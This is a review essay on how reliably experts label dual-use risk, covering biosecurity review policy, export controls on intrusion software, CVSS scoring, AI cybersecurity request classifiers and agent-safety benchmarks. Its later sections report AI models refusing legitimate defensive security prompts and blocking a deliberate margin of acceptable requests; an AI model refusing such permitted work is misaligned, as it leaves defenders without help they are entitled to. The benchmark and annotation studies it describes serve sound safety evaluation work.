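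Both the papers and the evidence had changed before the reversal, so it was not a fair retest of reliability, which would give the same reviewers the same material. The board said that new information had reduced its worries about immediate misuse and raised its estimate of the public health benefits. One dissatisfied member, in a letter that leaked to the press, instead blamed a bias towards finding a way out of a difficult situation, at the expense of a robust analysis of risks and benefits. Both accounts could be partly true.

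The split vote is better evidence of disagreement, because all 18 members were judging the same revised paper at the same meeting. The vote was 12 to 6, so two members picked at random would have voted the same way 53% of the time. They had also just discussed the paper together, which usually brings opinions closer. The board said its 2007 framework had informed the discussion, but as Rappert points out, that framework set out who should review what and gave no method for weighing future benefits against future harms.

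### Why reviewers flagged so little

H5N1 was also a rare case. Rappert's figures from journals and funders show that they almost never identified research as a concern. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three went to extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as potentially dual-use, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. Two journals screening the same papers and flagging them at that rate could agree on more than 99.9% of them without ever flagging the same one. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific merit.

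There may have been little to find, but Rappert thinks the review process itself explains much of the pattern. Reviewers look at one experiment at a time, and because experiments build on earlier work, someone can nearly always argue that previous papers had already revealed the worrying part. The system relies on researchers to report their own work, but they all have an interest in having it cleared, and surveys suggest that few know much about misuse. Reviewers also tend to assume the benefits of research while demanding evidence of the risks, which is scarce because there have been few biological attacks and any weapons programmes are secret.

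Some evidence suggests that formal reviews miss concerns that scientists have. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed something about their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those approached completed the survey, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true share could be much lower. It would still have to be several hundred times lower to match the journals' figures, though changing one's own plans is a much looser criterion than failing a security review.

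In March and April 2024, Gillum and colleagues surveyed 1,096 biosafety and biosecurity professionals. They received 541 responses and removed 21 from outside the United States. The survey asked whether the respondent's workplace conducted research subject to the DURC policy. Of those who answered yes or no, 52% in government, 38% in academia and 17% in commercial organisations said yes. By ownership, the shares were 43% at public institutions, 27% at private non-profits and 18% at private companies. Another 50 respondents, about 12% of those who gave any answer, did not know.

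These differences could reflect the work itself, since government laboratories have obvious reasons to study dangerous pathogens. But institutions with larger biosafety teams were also more likely to report DURC. Institutions that do riskier work may hire more safety staff, or more staff may find more to report, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The figures also count respondents, several of whom may work at the same institution. They are better evidence of where people use the label than of where the risky research is.

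### Eighteen experts and four projects

Measuring disagreement directly requires several reviewers to judge the same research independently. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) reports such a study with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. The study used four past projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. After a pilot survey with other experts, Greene and colleagues chose projects that seemed worrying enough to review but different enough to attract different ratings.

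| Project | Aim | Possible misuse | Experts who endorsed stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Use insects to carry a virus that protects crops from bacteria | Spreading harmful viruses in the same way | 2 of 8 |
| Non-canonical amino acids | Build proteins from a wider set of components | Designing new toxins | None |
| Immune escape | Make a fungus better at killing cockroaches | Making other pathogens more dangerous | None |
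| Psilocybin | Produce a psychedelic drug cheaply for mental health research | Theft, crime and harm to users | 1 of 8 |

For each project, participants read an anonymised packet of four to eight pages, then answered questions adapted from the US government's guide for DURC reviewers. The questions covered the nature, size and likelihood of possible harms and benefits. Participants then rated the overall risk to public health, agriculture, the environment or security on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Finally, they considered eight ways to manage the risk, from extra training to stopping the project. Participants could choose how many projects to assess, and 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students rated each one.

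On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels, though one unusual reviewer can widen a range considerably. A firmer result is that the experts' ratings showed no less variance than the students', although with so few experts per project the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The experts differed even more about the field as a whole. Their estimates of the percentage of current synthetic biology with the potential to be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%, with a mean of 46%. That mean is more than a thousand times the rate at which the Nature Publishing Group flagged papers. The two figures concern different bodies of work and different thresholds, but a gap that large suggests that "potential to be DURC" and "worth flagging" are very different labels.

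The experts also disagreed about how to manage the risks. Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed, on average, 60% of the time on whether to endorse each of eight measures. They agreed more often about modifying or stopping a project (81%), mainly because few of them wanted to do either, and only 53% of the time about the other six measures. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight measures, or 30%, and two people who endorsed measures at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time. The experts therefore agreed barely more often than they would have by chance (kappa is about 0.05 on these figures).

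Greene and colleagues estimated how often a real panel might include no expert who would stop a project. If a quarter of all experts would stop the insect project, as two of eight did in the study, a five-person panel has a (1 − 0.25)⁵, or 24%, chance of including none of them. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would stop, the chance is 51%. Whether anyone at an institution argued for stopping a project would then depend heavily on who sat on its panel. The inputs are very uncertain, however. With two out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 65%, so the chance for the insect project could be anywhere from under 1% to about 85%. Greene and colleagues also counted "seriously consider" as an endorsement, so an expert counted under "stop" may have wanted only a serious discussion.

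Experts rated the projects as less risky than students did, with an average of 2.32 compared with 2.93, and endorsed fewer safety measures. Most of the gap in ratings came from the psilocybin project, which experts rated at 1.80 and students at 3.50. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so, adding a sentence to the instructions to settle that question might remove much of the difference. Experts may also have expected more of the projects to fail, or have been more aware of the costs of safety measures.

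The expert reviewers gave the cockroach project the lowest average risk rating of the four, and none endorsed stopping it. However, iGEM regards it as a near miss and introduced new policies on gain-of-function projects (those that give an organism new or stronger abilities) after it. The packets left out iGEM's assessment, so the reviewers had no prompt to worry about the project. Without a reference standard, nobody can tell whether iGEM was too cautious or the reviewers overlooked something, so the validity of the ratings remains in question.

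### Reducing the disagreement

A more structured form may not help much. The students rated each project before and after answering the detailed questions, and their average ratings did not change. The experts gave only one rating, so this comparison covers only the students, and it doesn't show whether the questions made their reasons more alike.

Greene and colleagues recommend giving reviewers facts they are likely to lack, such as how often projects of a given type succeed and how many people have the skills to misuse them. They also recommend that panel members form their views privately and share them in full before any discussion, so that confident or senior members don't sway the others. Finally, they want reviewers to state on the form which specific harm they have in mind and how it would happen, because a single risk score doesn't show whether two reviewers fear the same thing.

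Better information won't settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. To resolve these, Greene and colleagues look to nuclear regulation, where officials set a conservative risk threshold that almost everyone would accept and require whatever measures are needed to stay below it. They concede that the risks of misused biology are much harder to model than those of reactor accidents. Their most practical suggestion is to make safety measures cheaper, because a panel doesn't need to agree on the size of a risk it can reduce cheaply.

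The study probably overstates the disagreement in ordinary reviews. Its participants worked alone and couldn't ask the project teams for more information, whereas institutions use panels. The four projects were borderline by design, and iGEM's rules exclude work that is plainly dangerous. Agreement would almost certainly be higher across a mixture of obvious and difficult cases. Four projects are also too few to establish which kinds of research divide experts most. The result still matters because borderline projects are the ones for which institutions need a panel, and the label has the most practical effect in those cases.

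### The rules since May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the month the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a new policy. The order also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in countries of concern such as China and suspended it elsewhere. According to a University of Maine compliance page, NIH applied the term to research that made infectious agents or toxins more able to cause disease or more transmissible.

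The suspensions show how much research a broad label can cover. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work was antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. By September 2025, the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025).

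The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It in effect creates three tiers for research inside the United States.

| Tier | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and could have significant negative consequences for society | Prohibited |
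| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Could potentially produce a listed outcome, and could have the same consequences | Allowed after an independent body checks that the work is not in the prohibited tier |
| Other research | Meets neither test | No special review |

The policy is only partly the shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach that officials describe. It drops the list of agents and covers any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing. But it still has a list of seven outcomes, which includes six of the seven experiments of concern from 2003 in some form. One of the additions is the recreation of extinct pathogens, which would include the 1918 influenza virus. In 2005 journals published a reconstruction of that virus after judging that the benefits outweighed the risks.

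Without the agent list, reviewers sort projects mainly by a few phrases about probability. A project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome loses its funding, while one that "could potentially" produce it goes to review. The policy separately defines having "the potential" for an outcome as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts, and excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't give a number for any of these phrases. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the possible benefits for medical countermeasures against the harm to society. Two reviewers who agree about the danger could therefore choose different tiers because they disagree about the benefits. In the iGEM study, ratings of benefit and risk were uncorrelated, so judgements of benefit could well be an additional source of disagreement.

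The penalties may also affect the labels. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years, so they have a reason to report borderline projects. However, the full risk assessment and a review that could take 90 days may discourage them from reporting. The independent body may audit up to 25% of each year's negative declarations, which might show which motive is stronger. If it publishes the results of such an audit, they would provide some of the evidence about missed cases that Rappert found lacking.

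As of late 2026, the new definitions have replaced the 2024 policy, but the suspension still governs the projects that officials flagged in 2025. One passage of the new policy gave funding agencies until 17 November to issue guidance, although another gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, listed no NIH guidance for the policy and advised institutions to keep watching for it.

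### What lists buy and what they cost

A list's strength is that different people will usually read it the same way. A researcher and an official can check whether a bacterium is one of 15 agents and get the same answer, even if their views on terrorism differ. Researchers can also find out before they apply whether a rule covers them. Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 policy for being specific, said its successor could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thought the new policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the new policy's broadly defined categories could stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks.

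Defenders of the new approach blame the old rules for the confusion. ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, argues that the policy replaces several "complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard. One standard may well be easier to follow than four overlapping documents, but it is probably no less subjective, since reviewers must now estimate probabilities and social consequences where they could previously begin with a list.

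The stronger argument against lists is that they miss some potentially dangerous research. None of the four iGEM projects involved a listed agent or a listed type of experiment, so neither the 2014 nor the 2024 policy would have required a formal review of any of them. Every institution that followed the lists would have agreed that the insect project didn't require one, yet a quarter of the experts in the study thought that stopping it deserved at least serious consideration. A list of the most dangerous human and livestock diseases is also unlikely to include mousepox, a virus of mice. Officials can add an agent once they know about a problem, but by then someone has usually done the experiment.

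The older policies encouraged institutions to look beyond the lists to cover this gap, but this made reviews inconsistent again. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, 52% of academic respondents said their workplace reviewed experiments that the DURC policy did not cover, compared with 40% in government and 28% in commercial organisations. The same experiment might therefore be reviewed at a university but not at a company.

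Greene and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by turning points of near-agreement into rules and leaving the rest to the panel. For example, participants recommended extra security for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, so institutions could require it by default for work on psychoactive compounds. Such rules would start from evidence that reviewers agree, but they would not cover hazards that no reviewer has thought of yet, and they would need regular revision as methods and countermeasures change.

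## How cybersecurity sorts tools, requests and severity

Like biologists, security specialists must choose between lists and judgement, but they face far more borderline cases. Few biologists handle pandemic pathogens, while people who protect computer networks use attackers' tools and methods every week. A middle tier in cybersecurity therefore has to include a large share of ordinary work.

### Intrusion software

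In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, tried to define a class of hacking software without mentioning anyone's intentions. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) sets out the definition. "Intrusion software" must be specially designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat protective measures. It must also either extract or modify data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside. The export controls cover systems built to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software.

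The drafters of this definition removed the user's intent from the test, but Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, argues that the definition still depends on the developer's intent. Nobody can tell from a program's code which execution path is the standard one, because "standard" means what the developers intended, and two experts could disagree about that. Developers sometimes decide only after an attack, in some cases 20 years later, that an old feature was a flaw. Debuggers and security patches also change execution paths, and defenders routinely have to get around protective measures because malware uses them too.

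The text also covered more than its drafters wanted. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they meant to control commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers exchange. The United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015, and strong objections led to the text being renegotiated in 2017, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2021). The resulting US rule took effect in March 2022.

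The amended rule exempts some exchanges of technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". DLA Piper (2021) quotes the first definition as covering communication with those responsible for fixing a flaw, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". Whether an exporter needs a licence can therefore depend on who receives a technical description and why. Officials had worked for eight years on an intent-neutral definition, and they made it workable partly by adding exemptions that depend on purpose.

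### The antivirus middle class

Antivirus companies have to sort every file they scan, and many use a category between clean and malicious for two kinds of program. "Potentially unwanted" programs, such as installers that add advertising software, annoy the computer's owner without attacking anyone. Hacking tools are hard to classify because either the owner or an intruder may have installed them.

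Antivirus makers classify dual-use tools differently. Microsoft lists "hacktool" as a type of malicious software. ESET puts password crackers and remote-access tools in a class called "potentially unsafe applications", which it doesn't detect by default. Kaspersky labels similar programs "not-a-virus". A researcher counting malicious files could therefore easily get different totals from two companies' products, even if both recognised every file correctly.

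### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) offers better evidence of how consistently specialists apply a written scheme. An evaluator answers eight questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker needs the victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score falls into one of five bands, from none to critical. According to the system's guidance, the result should not depend on who does the scoring.

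Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 users of CVSS 3.1 to score four flaws each. They focused on three questions that experienced evaluators had called troublesome. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of answers with the spread expected if people chose every answer equally often. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance.

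| Question | Flaw | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim do something? | Web flaw triggered by a link | 76% yes | 0.25 |
| Must the victim do something? | Web flaw triggered by visiting a page | 58% yes | 0.02 |
| Does the attack come over the network or locally? | Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Does the attack come over the network or locally? | Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
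| Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | Five flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes for each | 0.04 to 0.08 |

With answers split 58 to 42, two users picked at random would agree 51% of the time. Under the official guidance, the answer is yes because the victim has to visit the page, but many participants did not know this rule or did not accept it. On another flaw, about 60% of users chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network". The coefficient was 0.75, much higher than for Acrobat, mainly because those two answers are next to each other on the scale.

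Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band than they had the first time. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward. The near-even split suggests noise more than a general change of mind about how serious the flaws were.

These results probably overstate the inconsistency of everyday scoring. Wunder and colleagues chose the questions because people argued about them, and for the follow-up they picked flaws that participants had already disagreed about or that some did not consider flaws at all. Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in November 2023, dropped the question about harm beyond the flawed component. The participants had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, but only 11 had taken the official course on version 3.1, and about 30% had never read the documentation. Years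 of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, so enforcing use of the codebook might help more than hiring senior staff.

One participant thought a flaw deserved a low score and arbitrarily picked an answer that would produce one. Better documentation might not solve this problem. A formula can make a score look like the result of eight separate judgements even when the evaluator started with the overall score in mind.

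### Anthropic's four categories

AI companies have to sort requests as well as flaws, and must sort the requests before the model answers. In mid-2026, Anthropic published the categories its safety classifiers apply to cybersecurity requests for its model Claude Fable 5. These classifiers detect and block dangerous requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing or spreading malware | Block all |
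| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits, security assessments of industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
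| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, incident response, security training | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The blocks in the third row are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. It calls the acceptable requests blocked as a result the "safety margin", which consists of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. With a wider margin, the classifiers miss fewer high-risk requests but block more legitimate users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

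The classifier's blocks are therefore a poor substitute for risk labels. A researcher who counted every blocked request as risky would include many that Anthropic considers acceptable, and the count would rise whenever the company widened the margin, even if users' behaviour had not changed. The top category is also an imperfect guide to risk, since Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the items it prohibits.

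Anthropic's post gives no figure for how often two people would put the same request in the same category. Disagreements over whether a request is prohibited or high-risk would not affect an ordinary user, because both kinds are meant to be blocked. The boundary between high-risk and low-risk matters more, and it is probably harder to apply, because for requests to find flaws it depends on what other models can do.

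For some users, Anthropic has since based part of the decision on who is making the request. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, offers three levels of access to the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to verified individuals. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic still prohibits some uses at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent.

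A request to write an exploit can thus be acceptable from one customer and blocked from another. Reviewers can check a company registration or a testing certificate more consistently than they can judge a stranger's purpose, much as biosafety officers can check a list of organisms. But a credential only shows who the customer is, and a verified tester could still attack a system without permission. This is presumably why Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data.

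### Several labels in place of one

Another way to handle a crowded middle tier is to replace the single verdict with several ratings. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) rates each request on five dimensions and tells labellers to ignore the user's stated purpose.

| Dimension | What the labeller estimates | Levels |
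|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | 4 |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be, if the user meant harm | 5 |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the model's response would show | 4 |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve security | 4 |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | 5 |

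An organisation then writes a policy that turns the ratings into decisions. The strictest of three sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It refuses a request to review and improve the security settings of an internet domain because the experts rated the offensive risk as medium. The other two policies allow the same request. Two organisations can therefore accept the same ratings and disagree about what to permit. With a single label such as "dual-use", nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

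The extra dimensions also separate requests that coarser schemes group together. For example, a user might ask how to make software start automatically on a Windows computer or on network equipment. Three established frameworks for describing attacks classify the two requests identically, but Linder and colleagues rate the network version as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users.

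They publish no agreement statistics for any of this. They report only minor disagreement about offensive contribution, but call the labelling of expected frequency "highly subjective" because experts base it on where they have worked. They suggest using collected data instead. Some labels in the appendix, including a contribution of "primary execution", do not match any level in the published definitions. These labels may be left over from an earlier version of the scheme, which the team revised repeatedly while labelling.

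Rating a request on five dimensions also gives raters five chances to disagree. If two raters agreed 85% of the time on each dimension, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five only 44% of the time. A disagreement changes the decision only if the policy treats the two ratings differently, so a team should report agreement on the final decisions as well as on each dimension.

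*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 430 tasks, each built on a vulnerable piece of software and divided into three phases, for 1,290 phases in all. In the first phase, a model explains the flaw. In the second, it produces a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. In the third, it writes an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want. The benchmark counts every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky, so only the proofs of concept need individual labels.

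Three security researchers scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning less work remained before someone could misuse it. A score of 1 means it only shows that the flaw exists, and 4 means it already causes unauthorised harm or would with trivial changes. Their instructions were to ignore any claim that the work was authorised. Pairs of researchers gave exactly the same score 52.5% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha for ranked labels was 0.615, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.560 to 0.665. Even the top of that interval is just under 0.67, Krippendorff's minimum for a tentative conclusion. The labels may not have been fully independent, since the researchers could request a language model's opinion in the interface.

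Agreement looks better when the four scores are grouped into two, with the split between 2 and 3. The researchers agreed on the group in 82.4% of comparisons. If each researcher used each score about as often as it appears in the final labels, unweighted kappa would be roughly 0.31 on the four-point scale and 0.62 on the two-way split.

Unlike most such teams, Saebo and colleagues also tested whether the labels matched how much a working proof of concept helps a model write an exploit. They gave two models the same tasks with and without the proof. With a level 4 proof, the first model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15, and the second on 26, up from 21. With a level 3 proof, the first succeeded on 17 of 24, up from 14, and the second on 18, up from 11. Neither model succeeded on the tasks added to test level 1. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a combined label from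 three people who often disagree can still be informative on average.

Where the line between safe and risky requests is drawn has a large effect on a model's score. The benchmark's main score is the share of safe requests that a model answers plus the share of risky requests that it refuses, minus 1. A crude policy that answers every request for an explanation and refuses everything else would score differently if the line moved, even though it would still answer and refuse the same requests.

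| Proofs of concept counted as safe | Total safe requests | Score of the crude policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 1.00 |
| Level 1 | 529 | 0.81 |
| Levels 1 and 2 (the main setting) | 587 | 0.73 |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 667 | 0.64 |
| All | 860 | 0.50 |

At the main setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closest to this policy, with a score of 0.724. It was one of five closed models, out of seven tested, that refused every proof of concept and every exploit. Those five also refused 28% to 62% of the requests the benchmark counts as safe. The least restrictive of them is either overcautious or nearly perfect, depending almost entirely on whether a level 1 or 2 proof of concept should count as safe. The fixed label for exploits is also open to dispute, since Anthropic's Red Team Access exists partly to let approved organisations develop them.

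### Agreement by selection

A benchmark can also reach complete agreement by leaving out the cases people disagree about. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) introduce 3R-Bench, a set of 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk cybersecurity requests. They merged duplicates in 66,443 rows of crawled data to get 27,676 records, then set aside the roughly half that were structured entries about vulnerabilities or techniques. A language model screened the rest, with people deciding uncertain cases, which left 13,765 user questions from the site Security StackExchange.

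The team then chose 300 candidates by hand to cover the three categories. Three cybersecurity experts from the team reviewed each candidate independently, discussed their disagreements, and kept a request only if all three agreed that it suited its category. This rule guarantees 100% agreement on the 150 requests they kept, and the paper does not report the level of agreement before the discussion. It also does not report how many candidates the experts dropped because they could not agree, rather than because the requests were unclear or exceeded the 50 needed in each category.

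This procedure removes any request that one expert considers benign and another considers high-risk, unless someone changes their rating. Such requests are the most likely to cause trouble in practice. The ambiguous group doesn't replace them, since it contains requests that all three experts agreed were ambiguous. A labeller who matched the experts on all 150 requests might do much worse on the 13,465 eligible questions that never became candidates.

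A request is benign if it has a clear defensive, educational or authorised purpose, and high-risk if it seeks a capability that could directly enable harm, so some requests fit both definitions. For example, one user said he was testing the login limits on his own website. The experts classed his request as high-risk because of the capability he asked for, but another panel could reasonably have given more weight to his purpose.

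The benchmark is mainly used to compare how models respond to the same request in different conversations, and this selection does little harm there. But it would matter a great deal if someone cited the 150 requests as evidence that experts can reliably sort cybersecurity questions into three tiers.

### Labelling by vocabulary

The easiest way to label a request is by its words, but much of the harm from mislabelling falls on defenders, because they have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with rates from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude.

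| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without any of those words | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation, such as membership of the defending team | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorisation | 11.6% |
| About making systems more secure | 43.8% |
| About analysing malware | 34.3% |
| About analysing logs | 0% |

Models most often refused prompts that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation, rejecting half of them. When the team removed the claim from prompts that made one, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. An honest user can therefore get a worse label by supplying the context that a human labeller would want.

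However, the models did more than match words. The overall rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained any of the 11 words, so nearly nine in ten refusals must have involved prompts without them. Campbell and colleagues also found that the listed words and authorisation claims predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning predicted them well. Even if a defender avoided the word "exploit", the request would still be about something that resembles an attack.

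The study itself labels responses by vocabulary, counting one as a refusal if its text matches any of a list of phrases, including "potentially malicious". A complete, helpful answer about how to inspect a potentially malicious file would therefore count as a refusal. Such phrases are common in malware analysis and the other tasks with the highest refusal rates, so this method could inflate those rates.

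Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. They agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.80), but the phrase list matched their majority verdict only 80% of the time. It flagged 50% of the responses as refusals, while the researchers flagged 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That may not be right, because the 200 responses were probably not a typical sample. The list flagged only 12.2% of the full set.

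If half the sample came from flagged responses and half from the rest, 35 of the 100 responses the list flagged were not refusals, and it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. At those error rates, the true refusal rate across all 2,390 responses would be about 12.3%, almost the same as the published rate, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But about a third of the responses counted as refusals would have been answers, and more than a third of the real refusals would have been missed. The comparisons between tasks and between kinds of wording are less reliable than the overall rate, because the errors may not cancel out within each group.

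## How well human annotators agree about agent behaviour

Judging what an agent has done should be easier than judging a request or a tool, because the annotator can see which files the agent opened and which messages it sent. In agent-safety benchmarks from 2026, annotators usually agree about whether an action was safe, typically with a kappa of about 0.75 to 0.8. But most of these annotators had rules defining what counted as unsafe, often written for the specific case they were judging. Agreement about ordinary, unselected agent actions could be much lower.

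### The figures

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut recorded trajectories off just before a risky decision and had a model write the agent's next thought and action. Annotators judged whether the action was safe, which of six types it belonged to (carrying out the request, asking for confirmation, refusing and so on), and how far the agent recognised the risk in its thought. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method in PhoneSafety, a set of 700 risky moments on smartphones, such as a screen that requires payment before a download. Its annotators could also answer that the agent had done nothing useful, since an agent that taps the wrong part of the screen avoids harm without showing judgement.

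Three benchmarks cover whole trajectories. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long tasks with simulated tools. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 trajectories and labelled the unsafe ones by where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) turned each harmful task into a family of four tasks, including one that looks routine but is forbidden and one that looks risky but is authorised. Its annotators scored the agent's tool calls from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk).

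*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that reads images, not an agent. Its benchmark, JudiBench, is still useful here because it has four graded labels (allow, warn, review and refuse), and none of the agent benchmarks has a comparable middle tier.

| Benchmark | What annotators labelled | Labels | Annotators per item | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
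|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA-Eval | Safety of the next action | 2 | 3 | 84 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| AURA-Eval | Type of action | 6 | 3 | 77 | 78.4% | 0.73 |
| AURA-Eval | Risk recognition in the agent's thought | 4 | 3 | 82 | 63.8% | 0.51 |
| PhoneSafety | Next action, representative sample | 3 | 2 | 158 | 86.1% | 0.78 |
| PhoneSafety | Next action, borderline cases | 3 | 2 | 40 | 85.0% | 0.75 |
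| LPS-Bench | Safety of the trajectory | 3 | 2 | 216 | 97.2% | – |
| AgentBoundary | Risk of the tool calls | 4 | Several | 128 sets of four trajectories | 91.5% | – |
| AgentBoundary | Helpfulness | 4 | Several | 128 sets of four trajectories | 49.6% | – |
| JudiBench | How to handle a request or answer | 4 | 2 | 27,819 | 85.5% | 0.76 |
| ATBench | Source of the risk | 8 | 3 | 50 | 84.7%, against final labels | – |
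| ATBench | What the agent did wrong | 14 | 3 | 50 | 67.3%, against final labels | – |
| ATBench | Type of harm | 10 | 3 | 50 | 84.7%, against final labels | – |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the ATBench figures measure each annotator's agreement with the benchmark's own labels, the JudiBench items aren't agent actions, and the samples contain different mixtures of safe and unsafe behaviour. Even fairly high agreement leaves many disputed cases. In AURA-Eval, all three annotators agreed on 70 of the 84 actions and disagreed about whether the other 14, or one in six, were safe.

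### Which questions divide people

In AURA-Eval, annotators from one pool of six answered all three questions, and they agreed most on the binary safe/unsafe label. Agreement corrected for chance (alpha) was 0.76 for that label, 0.73 for the six action types and 0.51 for the four levels of risk recognition, so the number of labels explains only part of the difference. It is easy to see whether an agent refused or asked for confirmation. To rate risk recognition, an annotator has to decide whether the agent mentioned, say, a spending limit as a plain fact or as a reason for concern, and a single sentence can easily be read either way. The 0.51 also somewhat understates agreement, because the four levels are ordered and Shang and colleagues used a version of alpha that counts a disagreement between adjacent levels as heavily as one between the extremes.

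In ATBench, annotators matched the final labels equally often for the source of the risk (eight categories) and the type of harm (ten), but much less often for what the agent did wrong (14). Some of those 14 categories overlap. For example, choosing a malicious tool counts as "improper tool use" and running a malicious component counts as "insecure interaction or execution", so an agent that chooses a malicious tool and runs it has done both. Annotators can assign only one main label, so two who agree about what happened may still disagree about which failure was central.

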